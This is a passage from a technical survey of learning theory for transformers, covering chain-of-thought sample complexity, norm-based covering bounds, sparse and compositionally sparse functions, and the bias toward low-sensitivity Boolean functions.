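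For an arbitrary class, their learner takes a majority vote of several generators. The bound no longer contains $T$, but it has an extra factor of the dual VC dimension $d^*$, the VC dimension after functions and inputs swap roles. Since $d^*$ can be as large as $2^{d+1}$, the older bound may well be smaller for a complicated class and moderate $T$.

When the learner sees only final answers, the VC dimension can grow with the number of steps $T$ at almost any rate. Hanneke and colleagues show that for every rate $r$ that never decreases and satisfies $r(T_1+T_2)\le r(T_1)+r(T_2)$, some class has a $T$-step VC dimension between $r(T)$ and $2r(T)$. Their construction limits where the hidden sequences can contain a 1. With 1,000 steps, the class shatters 1,000 prompts if ones can appear anywhere, 31 if the allowed positions are spaced like the square numbers, and 10 if they are spaced like the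 powers of two.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that no dimension like VC or Littlestone dimension is finite exactly when the growth is slower than linear and also gives a bound on the growth. Suppose one existed, and let $M(i,T)$ be its bound for classes of dimension $i$. Each of these bounds grows more slowly than $T$, so we can build a rate that also grows more slowly than $T$ but eventually rises above $M(1,T)$, later above $M(2,T)$, and so on for every $i$. Some class has this rate. Its dimension must be finite because its growth is slower than linear, but its rate eventually exceeds the bound for every finite dimension, which is a contradiction.

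Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found the best possible rate when the data include the steps. The theorem covers any vocabulary, so it uses the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension in place of VC dimension. This is the largest $k$ for which the class produces a pseudo-cube on some $k$ strings. A pseudo-cube is a finite set of labelings in which, for every labeling and every string, some other labeling in the set differs on that string alone. With two tokens, a pseudo-cube has to contain all $2^k$ labelings, so the dimension equals the VC dimension. With three tokens, a pseudo-cube can leave some labelings out. For example, AA, AB, BB, BC, CC and CA form a pseudo-cube on two strings, although no choice of two tokens for each string appears in all four combinations.

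Li proves that the number of chains needed is proportional to this dimension divided by $\varepsilon$, plus the usual confidence term, even if a single wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong. No learner can do better in general, because with $T=1$ the task is ordinary next-token prediction. So in the worst case, up to a constant factor, learning to write a whole chain takes no more examples than learning to write one token. The result also covers chains that end at a stop token instead of after a fixed number of steps.

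The dimension of the chain class can exceed that of the next-token class, and Li gives an example in which it rises from 2 to at least 3. The proof therefore uses a dimension defined by a stricter kind of pseudo-cube, in which every shortened labeling appears an even number of times after any one string is deleted. This dimension never rises when the generator runs for more steps.

Li's learner is impractical because it must build a graph of all the chains the class could produce for each new prompt. Altabaa and colleagues' method is much simpler. It resamples the training chains with replacement, finds a generator for each resampled set that reproduces it, and picks every token by a majority vote of these generators. This achieves the optimal rate for a vocabulary of two tokens, and comes within a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size for larger ones.

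The vote works because the generators do not all fail at the same step. For any prompt, there is a step at which a generator trained on random data is most likely to go wrong. Predicting the token at that step is a single next-token problem, so its error rate does not depend on $T$. On most prompts, most of the generators are therefore right even at this worst step, and the majority vote is right at every step. A single generator lacks this protection. According to Altabaa and colleagues, Li proved that for some classes, an unlucky choice among the generators that fit the data adds a factor of $\log T$. At 95% confidence, the number of voters grows slowly, from 16 for $T=1{,}000$ to 26 for a million steps. A single generator can also be trained to reproduce the vote, using extra prompts without answers.

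| Learner that sees the steps (two tokens) | Examples needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Any generator that reproduces the chains | $(d\log T\,\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ |
| Majority vote with compression | $(dd^*\log(dd^*)\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ |
| Graph of all possible chains | $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ |
| Majority vote over resampled data | $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ |

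The constants omitted from these bounds are unrealistically large. Those in the bagging proof multiply to at least 87,000, so even a class with $d=1$ needs more than 87,000 chains before the error bound drops below 100%. The theorems are useful for understanding the trend with $T$, but not for choosing the size of a training set.

### Why a logarithm of length remains for transformers

Language models usually learn from chains by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens instead of its own. If some setting of the weights fits the data perfectly, teacher forcing amounts to finding a transformer that reproduces every training chain. Yang and colleagues show that this is close to optimal for hard-attention transformers with real weights. If $n$ is now the combined length of the prompt and chain, teacher forcing needs on the order of $LW\log(nW)/\varepsilon$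 chains, ignoring a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the confidence term. For some architectures, any learner that sees the chains needs at least on the order of $LW\log(nW/L)/\varepsilon$ of them.

The formula still depends on the chain length $T$. The theorems above removed this dependence for a next-token class that stays fixed as $T$ grows. A transformer's class instead gets richer as the context gets longer, because attention has more positions to choose from, and the chain is part of the context. The VC dimension for a single prediction therefore already contains a factor of $\log T$. Simply combining that VC dimension with the bound of Joshi and colleagues would add a second factor of $\log T$, which Yang and colleagues avoid by counting the behaviour on whole chains directly.

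In the chains used for their lower bound, the transformer writes out all binary strings of some length $q$ in order, and at the last step it looks up one bit in a row of this table determined by a weight. Everything before the answer is the same for every value of that weight, so a learner that sees the steps knows no more about the target than one that sees only the answer. The table takes about $q2^q$ tokens, so the number of labels the weight can set grows only as the logarithm of the chain's length.

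The theory explains less about a real transformer with rounded weights. The limit set by the size of the weight file is as loose as before, and showing the steps does not change it. Yang and colleagues do not cover softmax attention in this analysis, and they leave open how many examples a transformer needs when it learns from answers alone. If showing the steps helps such a model, the explanation must involve the content of the chains.

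### What one chain is worth

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this for a particular target and distribution of prompts. Take a function $h$ whose answers are wrong with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, and let $q_h$ be the probability that $h$ nevertheless agrees with the target on both the chain and the answer. The CoT information $I(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest value of $-\ln q_h$ over all such functions. A bad function then survives $m$ training chains with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$, and the union bound gives

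$$m\ge\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

This is the finite-class formula with $I(\varepsilon)$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the hardest function to rule out gives a wrong answer on 1% of prompts but writes a different chain on half of them. Then $I$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and one example with its chain is as useful as about 69 examples with only the answer. $I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, so in the realizable case the steps cannot weaken this guarantee. If the steps have nothing to do with the answer, they don't improve it. If each chain states the whole rule, $I$ is infinite and one example is enough.

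Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula in two simulations. The first used finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states, and accept or reject the string based on the last state. The chain was the list of states visited. For strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that learning the target exactly would take about 600 times fewer examples with the steps than without, and the observed reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Longer strings made each chain more informative because each string passed through more of the machine's transitions. Most of the information was in the early part of the chain, so revealing more of it helped less and less.

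The second simulation used the thresholds from the example at the start of this section, with a window of eight bits and 16 steps. $I$ was about 0.32, and the smallest possible nonzero error in the answers was about 0.05. With $3^8$ weight settings, the formula gives about 37 chains or 236 answers for 95% confidence, a predicted saving of about sixfold. The measured saving was about fivefold.

The predictions are good at realistic numbers of examples. But the learner in these simulations picked at random among all the functions that fit the data, which is possible only for tiny classes. None of the simulations trained a transformer. Gradient descent also gains from intermediate steps in ways that this measure leaves out, most clearly on parity. And no one can compute $I$ for a language model, since that means comparing the target with every function the model could have learned instead.

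### Imperfect teachers

All the guarantees so far assume that some function in the class reproduces the training chains exactly. But the people or models that write real chains skip steps, make mistakes and may reason in ways that no function in the class can reproduce. *CoT Information* describes an extreme case, in which the class contains a function with perfect answers but none that ever matches a chain. Every function has a chain error of 100%, so a learner that minimizes this error can't distinguish the right one, while a learner that ignores the steps succeeds. In less extreme cases, the steps help if functions with worse answers also have clearly worse chains.

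Real chains are also random and rarely unique. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a theorem may have many valid proofs, but their framework accepts only one output. Altabaa and colleagues cite a result that when no model in the class fits the data, the error of next-token prediction relative to the best model must grow with length for a broad family of training objectives. They also cite experiments in which teacher forcing failed on simple planning tasks. The independence from $T$ may therefore not carry over to ordinary language models. It also does not cover chains longer than those in training, because the theory uses the same $T$ in training and testing.

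However, the steps can sometimes show which rule is correct when the answers alone cannot. In the 400-bit task, suppose again that bits 212 and 301 are equal in every training string. Then the AND of bits 5, 90 and 212 matches the AND of bits 5, 90 and 301 on every training string, but the two can differ on new strings. If the chain of thought names the positions the rule uses, one example is enough to tell the rules apart. Listing only the three bit values doesn't help, because they are the same under both rules in every training example.

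## Sparsity: functions that depend on a few positions

A function is sparse if it depends on only $s$ of its $n$ input positions, where $s$ is much smaller than $n$. The AND of three hidden bits in a 400-bit input, for example, has $s=3$ and $n=400$. There are $\binom{n}{s}$ ways to choose the positions, and the logarithm of this number grows only as $s\log n$. A learner restricted to sparse functions therefore needs few extra examples when the input gets longer. A transformer is not restricted to sparse functions, but one with small weights can have nearly the same advantage.

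Sparsity has other meanings in machine learning. A network has sparse features if only a few of its features are active on any one input, and interpretability researchers use this to try to break a model's activations into understandable parts. A network has sparse weights if most of its weights are zero, which makes its file smaller and so tightens a compression bound. A function is compositionally sparse if it is built from smaller functions that each depend on only a few values, even if the whole function depends on every position.

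One of these properties often holds without the others. A network can compute the hidden AND with a million nonzero weights. The XOR of all 400 bits depends on every position, but a chain of 399 two-bit XORs can compute it. It is also a single term in a Fourier expansion. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) notes that sparsity depends on the chosen basis, and calls its proper definition an open question.

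### Covering numbers

A transformer with real weights can compute infinitely many functions, but many of them are almost the same. A cover at scale $\varepsilon$ is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list at all the training inputs. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. For the functions $wx$ with $w$ between $-1$ and 1 and $x$ between 0 and 1, the ten weights $-0.9,-0.7,\dots,0.9$ give a cover at scale 0.1. The logarithm of the covering number can replace $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ in a generalization bound if the bound also includes a term for the approximation error.

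Rounding each weight separately gives a cover whose size has a logarithm proportional to the number of weights. Norm-based bounds instead use a limit on the overall size of the weights. For example, suppose a linear function $w\cdot x$ has a weight vector $w$ of length at most $B$ and inputs of length at most 1. Given any $N$ such inputs, a suitably scaled sum of about $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ of them can replace $w$ and change the function's output on those inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. There are about $N$ choices for each term of the sum, so the logarithm of the covering number is about $(B/\varepsilon)^2\ln N$, however many entries $w$ has.

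Edelman and colleagues use covers of this kind for the weight matrices of an attention layer. A training set of $m$ strings with $n$ tokens each contains $N=mn$ token vectors, so the context length $n$ appears inside a logarithm. For 200 strings of 400 tokens, $\ln N$ is 11.3, and doubling the string length adds only 0.7.

### Why softmax errors do not add up

The cover approximates each attention score to within an error $\eta$, but a head combines $n$ scores. If their errors added up, the total could reach $n\eta$, and keeping it below $\varepsilon$ would require an $\eta$ of about $\varepsilon/n$. Since the logarithm of the covering number grows as $1/\eta^2$, this would multiply the logarithm by $n^2$.

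The normalization in softmax keeps small score errors from adding up across tokens. If every score changes by at most $\eta$, each exponential changes by a factor between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$, and so does their sum. Each attention weight therefore changes by a factor between $e^{-2\eta}$ and $e^{2\eta}$. Since the weights sum to one, their changes add up to at most $e^{2\eta}-1$, which is about $2\eta$ when $\eta$ is small. With 10,000 tokens and an error of 0.01 in every score, the total change in the attention weights is at most about 0.02, although the score errors could add up to 100. The head's output is an average of value vectors under these weights, so the bound on its change depends on the largest score error, not the sum of the errors.

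The resulting bound on the generalization gap of one layer, with 99% confidence, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\log n}{m}},$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors, where $C$ is a polynomial in the norms of the weight matrices. For a fixed gap and fixed norms, the number of examples therefore grows as $\log n$. The extension to several layers contains the factor that grows exponentially with depth, which Sakai and Imaizumi later avoided for matrices of low rank.

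### Selecting the positions and storing the function

The bound is useful only if small weights can compute sparse functions. Edelman and colleagues prove that one attention head followed by a feed-forward layer can compute any function of $s$ bits, and they call this sparse variable creation.

The head selects the relevant positions by their position vectors. If these vectors are nearly perpendicular, a query made from the sum of three of them gives high scores to those three positions and scores near zero to the rest. For the hidden AND with $n=400$, scores of 10 at the three positions and 0 elsewhere put 99.4% of the attention on the three. The head then outputs approximately the average $a$ of the three bits. Since $a$ is 1 if all three bits are 1 and at most $2/3$ otherwise, a single ReLU, $\max(0,3a-2)$, computes the AND.

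AND is symmetric, since its output depends only on the number of 1s. For symmetric functions, the required weight norms grow only polynomially with $s$. For other functions, the head's output must also preserve which bit came from which position, which it can do if each value vector encodes the bit and its position together. The feed-forward layer can then store the function as a table, with one neuron for each of the $2^s$ patterns of bits. The weight norms in this construction grow as $2^{O(s)}$, and the bound on the number of examples grows with them.

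Even a learner that knows the $s$ relevant positions has to learn up to $2^s$ unrelated table entries, so some exponential dependence on $s$ is unavoidable. For $s=10$ and $n=400$, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the positions is 44.7, while the logarithm of the number of possible tables is $1{,}024\ln 2$, or about 710. A longer context therefore adds little to the total, but each additional relevant position doubles the size of the table.

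### The hidden AND

The theorem shows that a transformer layer can express the AND and that few examples are enough for small-norm layers. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds small weights that compute the AND. Edelman and colleagues tested this by training transformer layers on random strings with the AND of three hidden bits as the label.

A transformer trained on 400-bit strings overfitted with 100 examples and learned the rule with 200. In the final version of the paper, which used 300-bit strings, a transformer overfitted with 50 examples and learned the rule with 200, with the threshold at about 70. The rule is an AND of three bits, and 300 positions give 4.46 million possible triples, so no learner could reliably identify the right one from fewer than 23 labels. For uniformly random bits, the finite-class formula guarantees success with 147 examples at 95% confidence. The transformer's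 threshold falls between these two figures, although its hypothesis class contains far more than ANDs.

Edelman and colleagues also varied the input length $n$ and measured how large the training set had to be to avoid overfitting. The required size grew at a rate consistent with $\log n$. They trained transformers on the XOR of three hidden bits as well, a function that is harder to learn by gradient descent.

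The theory therefore predicts the right trend for the hidden AND, and simple counting gives a realistic number of examples. The norm-based theorem gives less support for that number because it leaves constants and the polynomial in the norms unspecified. It also assumes that the weights are small, so using it to explain why training finds the AND requires explaining why training keeps the weights small.

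### Bounds that do not mention the context length

*Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) removes the remaining $\log n$ by covering the weight matrices themselves. This makes the cover accurate for every possible token, whereas Edelman and colleagues need a cover that is accurate at the $mn$ token vectors in the training data.

Suppose the absolute values of the entries in a matrix add up to at most $B$. We can draw entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute values, and replace the matrix with the scaled average of $k$ draws. Some set of draws comes within $B/\sqrt{k}$ of the original. If the matrix has $D$ entries, there are at most $2D+1$ options for each draw, counting both signs and zero, so the logarithm of the covering number for unit-length inputs is at most

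$$\left(\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\ln(2D+1).$$

For a 64 by 64 matrix with $B=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this is about 901. The number of tokens does not appear in the formula, and the number of weights appears only inside the logarithm.

The context length still matters because it affects the weights a transformer needs. Any learner needs at least $\log_2 n$ yes-no labels to identify one of $n$ positions, so the sample complexity of a class that can select any position must grow with $n$. In the construction for the hidden AND, the score at the relevant positions must rise from 10 to about 15.5 to keep the same share of attention when the context grows from 400 to 100,000 tokens. The position vectors also need more entries to remain nearly perpendicular. A bound with fixed norms and a fixed embedding size leaves out these requirements.

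Trauger and Tewari trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to predict the majority vote of nine hidden bits. They used 300 training examples and varied the string length from 20 to 200 bits, with five runs at each length. Neither the largest total weight nor the largest generalization gap showed a trend with length, and the best accuracy levelled off.

The result is compatible with logarithmic growth. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine positions out of 20 and about $10^{15}$ ways to choose them out of 200, so the minimum number of labels rises from 18 to 51, still far below 300. The attention score needed for a fixed share of attention rises by only about 2.9 over the same range, which would be hard to see in the sum of all the weights.

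### When the relevant positions change with the input

In the hidden AND, the relevant bits are always in the same places, but in text the positions of the relevant words vary. The name that answers a question may be the fifth word of one document and the five-hundredth of another, and the prompt indicates which words matter. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) study a task with this property in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*

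Every position $i$ in the input holds a vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries and a list of $s$ positions. The correct output at $i$ is $g$ applied to the vectors at the listed positions, where $g$ is a fixed, unknown function. Suppose three positions hold the numbers 5, 2 and 9, with pointers to positions 3, 1 and 2 respectively. If $g$ copies the number it receives, the outputs are 9, 5 and 2. In a simpler version of the task, all positions in an input share the same list, but the list changes from input to input.

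For a one-layer transformer with $s$ heads, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed depends on $n$ only through logarithmic factors and grows polynomially with $s$, $d$ and the size of the network needed to compute $g$. Each head follows one pointer by matching the pointer's code to the code of the position it points to, and the feed-forward layer computes $g$.

They also prove that too few heads cannot work in general, even with unlimited data. One head can select several positions, as in the hidden AND, but it outputs only a weighted average of their contents. The numbers 3 and $-3$ have the same average as 0 and 0, but their squares sum to 18 instead of 0. The proof uses a function of this kind, a sum of squared lengths. If $g$ is an average, one head is enough.

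The other architectures need more data as the input gets longer:

| Architecture | Same list at every position | Different list at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with $s$ heads | Logarithmic in $n$ | Logarithmic in $n$ |
| Recurrent network | Logarithmic in $n$ | At least $n^c$ for some constant $c>0$ |
| Feed-forward network | At least of order $nd$ | At least of order $nd$ |

The entries show only the dependence on length, apart from the factor $d$ in the last row, and "logarithmic" allows powers of $\log n$.

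In this comparison, the first layer of a feed-forward network multiplies all $nd$ input numbers by one weight matrix. Gradient descent with weight decay ends at weights that are combinations of the $m$ training inputs, so the network's output depends on at most $m$ directions of the $nd$-dimensional input space. The correct output may depend on the other directions. For $s=1$ and a suitable linear $g$, the average squared error is at least $1-m/(nd)$, while always answering 0 gives an error of 1. With $n=100$ and $d=10$, a network of any width has an error of at least 0.5 after 500 examples.

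A recurrent network reads the string in order and keeps a summary in a hidden state. If all positions share one list, the network can keep only the listed vectors. If every position has its own list, the summary must hold information about nearly all the vectors, and the weights must be large enough to preserve it. The lower bound applies to a learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data well, and holds for recurrent networks of any size.

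In experiments with $s=1$ and $d=10$, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues counted how many fresh examples each network needed to reach a fixed error. On the task with separate pointers, both feed-forward and recurrent networks needed a large number of examples as $n$ grew. With a shared pointer, the number recurrent networks needed was closer to the number for transformers. At $n=100$, the attention weights found by ordinary training matched those in the proof.

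The threshold in the harder experiment was a squared error of 0.7, so a network could pass while explaining only about 30% of the variation in the output. The threshold for the simpler task was 0.02. The transformer also received each pointer in a convenient code, which Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect earlier layers to learn in practice. This code does not explain the gap in the theorems, because their lower bounds let the other networks process the pointers in any way. The positive theorem for transformers assumes that the learner finds the best weights within a norm limit. The only evidence that gradient descent finds them is that the trained weights matched the constructed ones.

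### Strings longer than the training data

A bound that grows as $\log n$ compares separate training runs, with each model tested on strings like those it learned from. It doesn't cover a model trained on strings of 400 tokens and then given strings of 4,000. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a guarantee for this case. Its transformers use softmax attention and fixed-precision numbers but have no position vectors, so the result does not directly apply to selecting bit 212.

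The proof compares the trained transformer with the target, another transformer of the same kind. A finite automaton can read a string and detect whether the two ever disagree. The automaton can stay in a state for many steps but never returns to one it has left. If it can reach a disagreement, it can do so on a string no longer than its longest chain of states. So there is a length $C$ such that two transformers that agree on all strings of length up to $C$ agree on all strings.

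Random strings of length $C$ seldom take the automaton through the whole chain. For an alphabet of two symbols and training strings of maximum length $K$, Henry and colleagues' bound on the error for longer strings is inversely proportional to the number of examples $m$ times the probability of getting at least $C$ heads in $K$ fair coin flips. If $C=15$, this probability is 1 in 32,768 for $K=15$ but 57% for $K=30$. Doubling the maximum length from 15 to 30 therefore reduces the number of examples required by a factor of nearly 19,000. Beyond that, lengthening the strings helps little, and adding examples matters more. In their experiments, too, longer training strings could be much more efficient than more strings for the same total number of tokens.

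The theorem also covers a learner that draws weights at random until they fit the data. Such a learner favours functions that many weight settings produce. Many weight settings of a larger transformer produce the same function as a given small transformer, so the bound on the number of examples grows with the product of the two widths instead of the square of the larger one. This is one way the architecture could favour simple rules, provided gradient descent resembles drawing weights at random.

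The critical length is far too large to use for a language model. One formula for $C$ contains the number of representable values raised to the power $D_h+1$, where $D_h$ is the number of entries per head. With 16-bit numbers and 64 entries per head, this power is about $10^{313}$. The other formula grows exponentially with the size of the alphabet and the number of layers.

### Functions built from small parts

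Many tasks depend on far more than a few positions. A summary may depend on every paragraph of a document, and the sum of a list depends on every number. Compositional sparsity covers such cases because it treats a function as a composition of simpler ones and limits the number of inputs to each of those, not the number of inputs to the whole function. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) argues that compositional sparsity explains why deep learning works.

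Standard methods need on the order of $10^{1000}$ parameters to approximate a generic function of 1,000 variables with one bounded derivative to an accuracy of 0.1. They need only about 100 for a function of two variables. A network whose connections match the parts of a compositionally sparse function can approximate each part separately and avoid this exponential growth. Poggio argues that this structure also makes optimization tractable and reduces the number of examples needed.

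Poggio's central theorem states that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A polynomial-time computation can be unrolled into a circuit with polynomially many gates, each of which reads only a few values. The circuit's depth has to grow with the input, since $L$ levels of gates with $k$ inputs each can reach at most $k^L$ positions.

This theorem's generality is also the main objection to the explanation. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) themselves describe compositional sparsity as "not very restrictive" in *Position*. The hidden AND, the XOR and a lookup table of the training examples all have this property, so it cannot determine which of them a transformer will learn. It also does not guarantee that learning is feasible. Linear thresholds applied repeatedly to a string are compositionally sparse, but Joshi and colleagues proved that, under a standard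 hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from final answers alone.

Poggio replies that each part is easy to learn if the data reveal its inputs and output, as they may in next-token prediction. This agrees with the results of Joshi and colleagues for a chain of thought that writes out every step. But ordinary text shows only some of the intermediate results a writer used, and the training data don't contain the values inside a network's layers.

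Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, quote an earlier admission that this line of argument does not explain why practical problems should have the required structure. As a counterexample, they offer the path of a mass under the gravity of several others, which they say a few functions of small subsets of the inputs cannot determine. However, the force between two masses depends only on those two, and a simulation can add up such forces over many short steps. For a fixed time and accuracy, the path therefore fits the definition if we allow many such functions instead of a few, so the example mainly shows how little the definition excludes.

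Poggio also predicts that if the feed-forward layers of a trained transformer compute parts with $k$ inputs, then all but roughly $k$ weights in each row or column should be removable with little loss of accuracy. Poggio cites evidence that some language models tolerate the removal of up to 99% of their weights. The theorem alone does not imply the prediction, because it guarantees only that some sparse network computes the function, and gradient descent could find a dense network that computes the same function.

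Counting gates would distinguish more functions. Two gates with two inputs each can compute the hidden AND. For a lookup table of 154 examples, the obvious circuit needs about 7,600 gates, because it compares the input with each of the roughly 19 stored strings whose label is 1. A preference for small circuits would therefore favour the AND over the table, as a preference for short files would. It would not favour the AND over the XOR, which also takes two gates.

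## The bias toward functions of low sensitivity

Sensitivity to single bits distinguishes the AND of three hidden bits from their XOR, whereas gate counts and file lengths do not. Flipping one hidden bit always changes the XOR, but it changes the AND only when the other two hidden bits are both 1.

### The Fourier expansion

Write each bit, and the output, as 1 or $-1$ instead of 1 or 0. Every function $f$ of $n$ bits is then a unique sum of parities,

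$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of positions. The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the average of $f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ over all $2^n$ strings, so it measures the correlation between $f$ and the parity of the bits in $S$.

The majority of three bits agrees with $x_1$ on six of the eight strings and disagrees on two, which gives a coefficient of $(6-2)/8=\tfrac12$. The same holds for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Majority agrees with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ only on the two strings whose bits are all equal, so that coefficient is $(2-6)/8=-\tfrac12$. The other coefficients are zero, and

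$$\mathrm{Maj}(x)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3,\qquad \mathrm{Parity}(x)=x_1x_2x_3.$$

The degree of a function is the size of the largest set $S$ with a nonzero coefficient, which is 3 for both. For outputs of $\pm1$ the squared coefficients add up to 1, so we can treat them as weights. Average sensitivity, the expected number of bits whose flip changes the output, equals the average size of $S$ under these weights:

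$$I(f)=\sum_S|S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

Majority on three bits has weight $\tfrac34$ on single bits and $\tfrac14$ on the triple, so $I=1\cdot\tfrac34+3\cdot\tfrac14=1.5$. Counting flips gives the same answer. No single flip changes the majority of a unanimous string, and two of the three flips change it on each of the other six strings, so the average is $12/8=1.5$. Every flip changes the parity of three bits, so parity has $I=3$.

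| Function | Degree | Average sensitivity | Strings that no single flip affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all $n$ bits | $n$ | $n$ | None |
| Majority of $n$ bits ($n$ odd and large) | $n$ | About $0.8\sqrt n$ | Most |
| FIRST, which returns the first bit | 1 | 1 | None |
| XOR of three hidden bits | 3 | 3 | None |
| AND of three hidden bits | 3 | 0.75 | Half |
| Lookup table of 154 examples of the AND | Up to 400 | Almost 0 | Nearly all |

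The last row shows a problem with using average sensitivity alone. Almost no flip changes the table's output, so a learner that minimized only average sensitivity would choose the table over the AND. Degree gives the opposite ranking. The table's degree is 400, the maximum, if an odd number of the stored strings have the label 1.

### The hypothesis and its origin

The low-sensitivity hypothesis is that transformers favour functions of low average sensitivity and low degree, both when their weights are random and when they are trained on data that several functions fit. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. With random weights, transformers were more biased towards low-sensitivity functions than LSTMs were. Both architectures learned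 less sensitive functions first, but transformers ended training with less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. When some training labels were wrong, transformers still learned sparse functions almost perfectly, while LSTMs overfitted.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the bias to the architecture. An attention head averages over $n$ positions, so flipping one bit usually changes its output by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network must amplify that small change. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which may be close to zero. But a slight change in the weights moves the standard deviation away from zero and removes the amplification.

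Hahn and Rofin prove this for sufficiently wide transformers. If we add random noise of any fixed size, however small, to the weights, the expected squared change in a $\pm1$ output on long inputs is at least about $I(f)/n$. This ratio is 1 for parity at every length and tends to zero for majority and FIRST. A transformer that computes parity must therefore be at a very sharp minimum of the loss. In their experiments, the loss landscape became steeper with input length for parity but hardly changed for majority. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that a chain of thought makes the minimum much less sharp.

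### Functions that random weights never compute

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, consider how sensitivity is distributed over strings as well as its average. They draw all the weights at random from a bounded region, with fixed position vectors. For embeddings with $d$ entries and $L$ layers, they prove that with probability 1 the resulting transformer has at least

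$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length $n$. The weight settings that compute a function with fewer such strings at all lengths therefore have measure zero, meaning that a random draw has no chance of landing on one.

The proof starts with a single input string. Layer normalization amplifies strongly only if all $d$ entries of some vector are nearly equal, and random weights make this very unlikely when $d$ is large compared with $L$. Without strong amplification, the change in output from flipping one bit shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem requires correct outputs to be at least a fixed distance above or below zero, so for large enough $n$ no single flip can change the answer. The probabilities of failure at successive lengths have a finite sum, so with probability 1 failures occur at only finitely many lengths.

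This criterion separates the two rules about hidden bits. Half of all strings have sensitivity 0 under the AND, far more than the theorem requires, but none do under the XOR. The criterion also rules out FIRST, even though its average sensitivity is only 1, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer, so no string has sensitivity 0.

Yet every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. They attribute the discrepancy to the theorem being asymptotic. With $d=512$ and $L=6$, the theorem implies that about $n^{37.6}$ strings have sensitivity 0. This exceeds the total number of strings, $2^n$, until $n$ reaches about 312, so the theorem can only start to apply at roughly that length. The true threshold could be far higher. For inputs of moderate length, average sensitivity predicts the results on FIRST better.

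The theorem also omits the small constant that implementations add to the denominator of layer normalization to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this constant, no fixed transformer can compute any non-constant function at every length with the required margin, which rules out majority as well as parity. Even without the constant, the claim that the weights computing majority have positive measure is only a conjecture.

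### Counting functions and training networks

A bias toward insensitive functions would be uninteresting if most functions were insensitive. Kövér and colleagues check whether they are by labeling every binary string of length $n$ with a coin flip. Each string then has sensitivity 0 with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average one of the $2^n$ strings has sensitivity 0, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. For random transformers on long inputs, that chance is 100%.

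The typical values differ much more. Flipping a bit changes a random function's output half the time, so most functions on inputs of length 100 have an average sensitivity of about 50. The random transformers in the experiments clustered near 0 instead, under all four methods of drawing the weights.

But these networks may give nearly the same output for every input. The variance of a function's output is at most its average sensitivity, since every non-constant term in the Fourier expansion has $|S|\ge1$. An average sensitivity near 0 therefore implies a nearly constant output. The bias at initialization shows that random transformers seldom compute parity, but it gives little information about which non-constant rule training will find.

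Kövér and colleagues use a Bayesian argument to extend the result to trained networks. If training amounted to updating a prior over weights, a set with prior probability zero would still have probability zero afterwards. But gradient descent is not exactly Bayesian, and the relevant set has measure zero only because one weight setting must work at every long length. At any single length there are finitely many strings, so if some weights classify them all correctly by a positive margin, so does every weight setting in a small region around those weights. Training on strings of 100 bits can reach such a region, as it did for the models that learned FIRST.

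In the experiments, training moved transformers well away from their initial bias toward low sensitivity when the target was majority, but not far enough when it was parity. Models trained on majority had the correct sensitivities, near 0 on most strings and near 50 on almost balanced ones. Models trained on parity had more sensitive strings than before training, but they did not reach the sensitivity of 100 that parity requires on every string.

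### A guarantee for low-degree functions

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a PAC-Bayes bound from flatness. They use weights with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a compressed file. If the minimum is flat, the noise hardly raises the training loss, and the noisy weights contain less precise information about the data.

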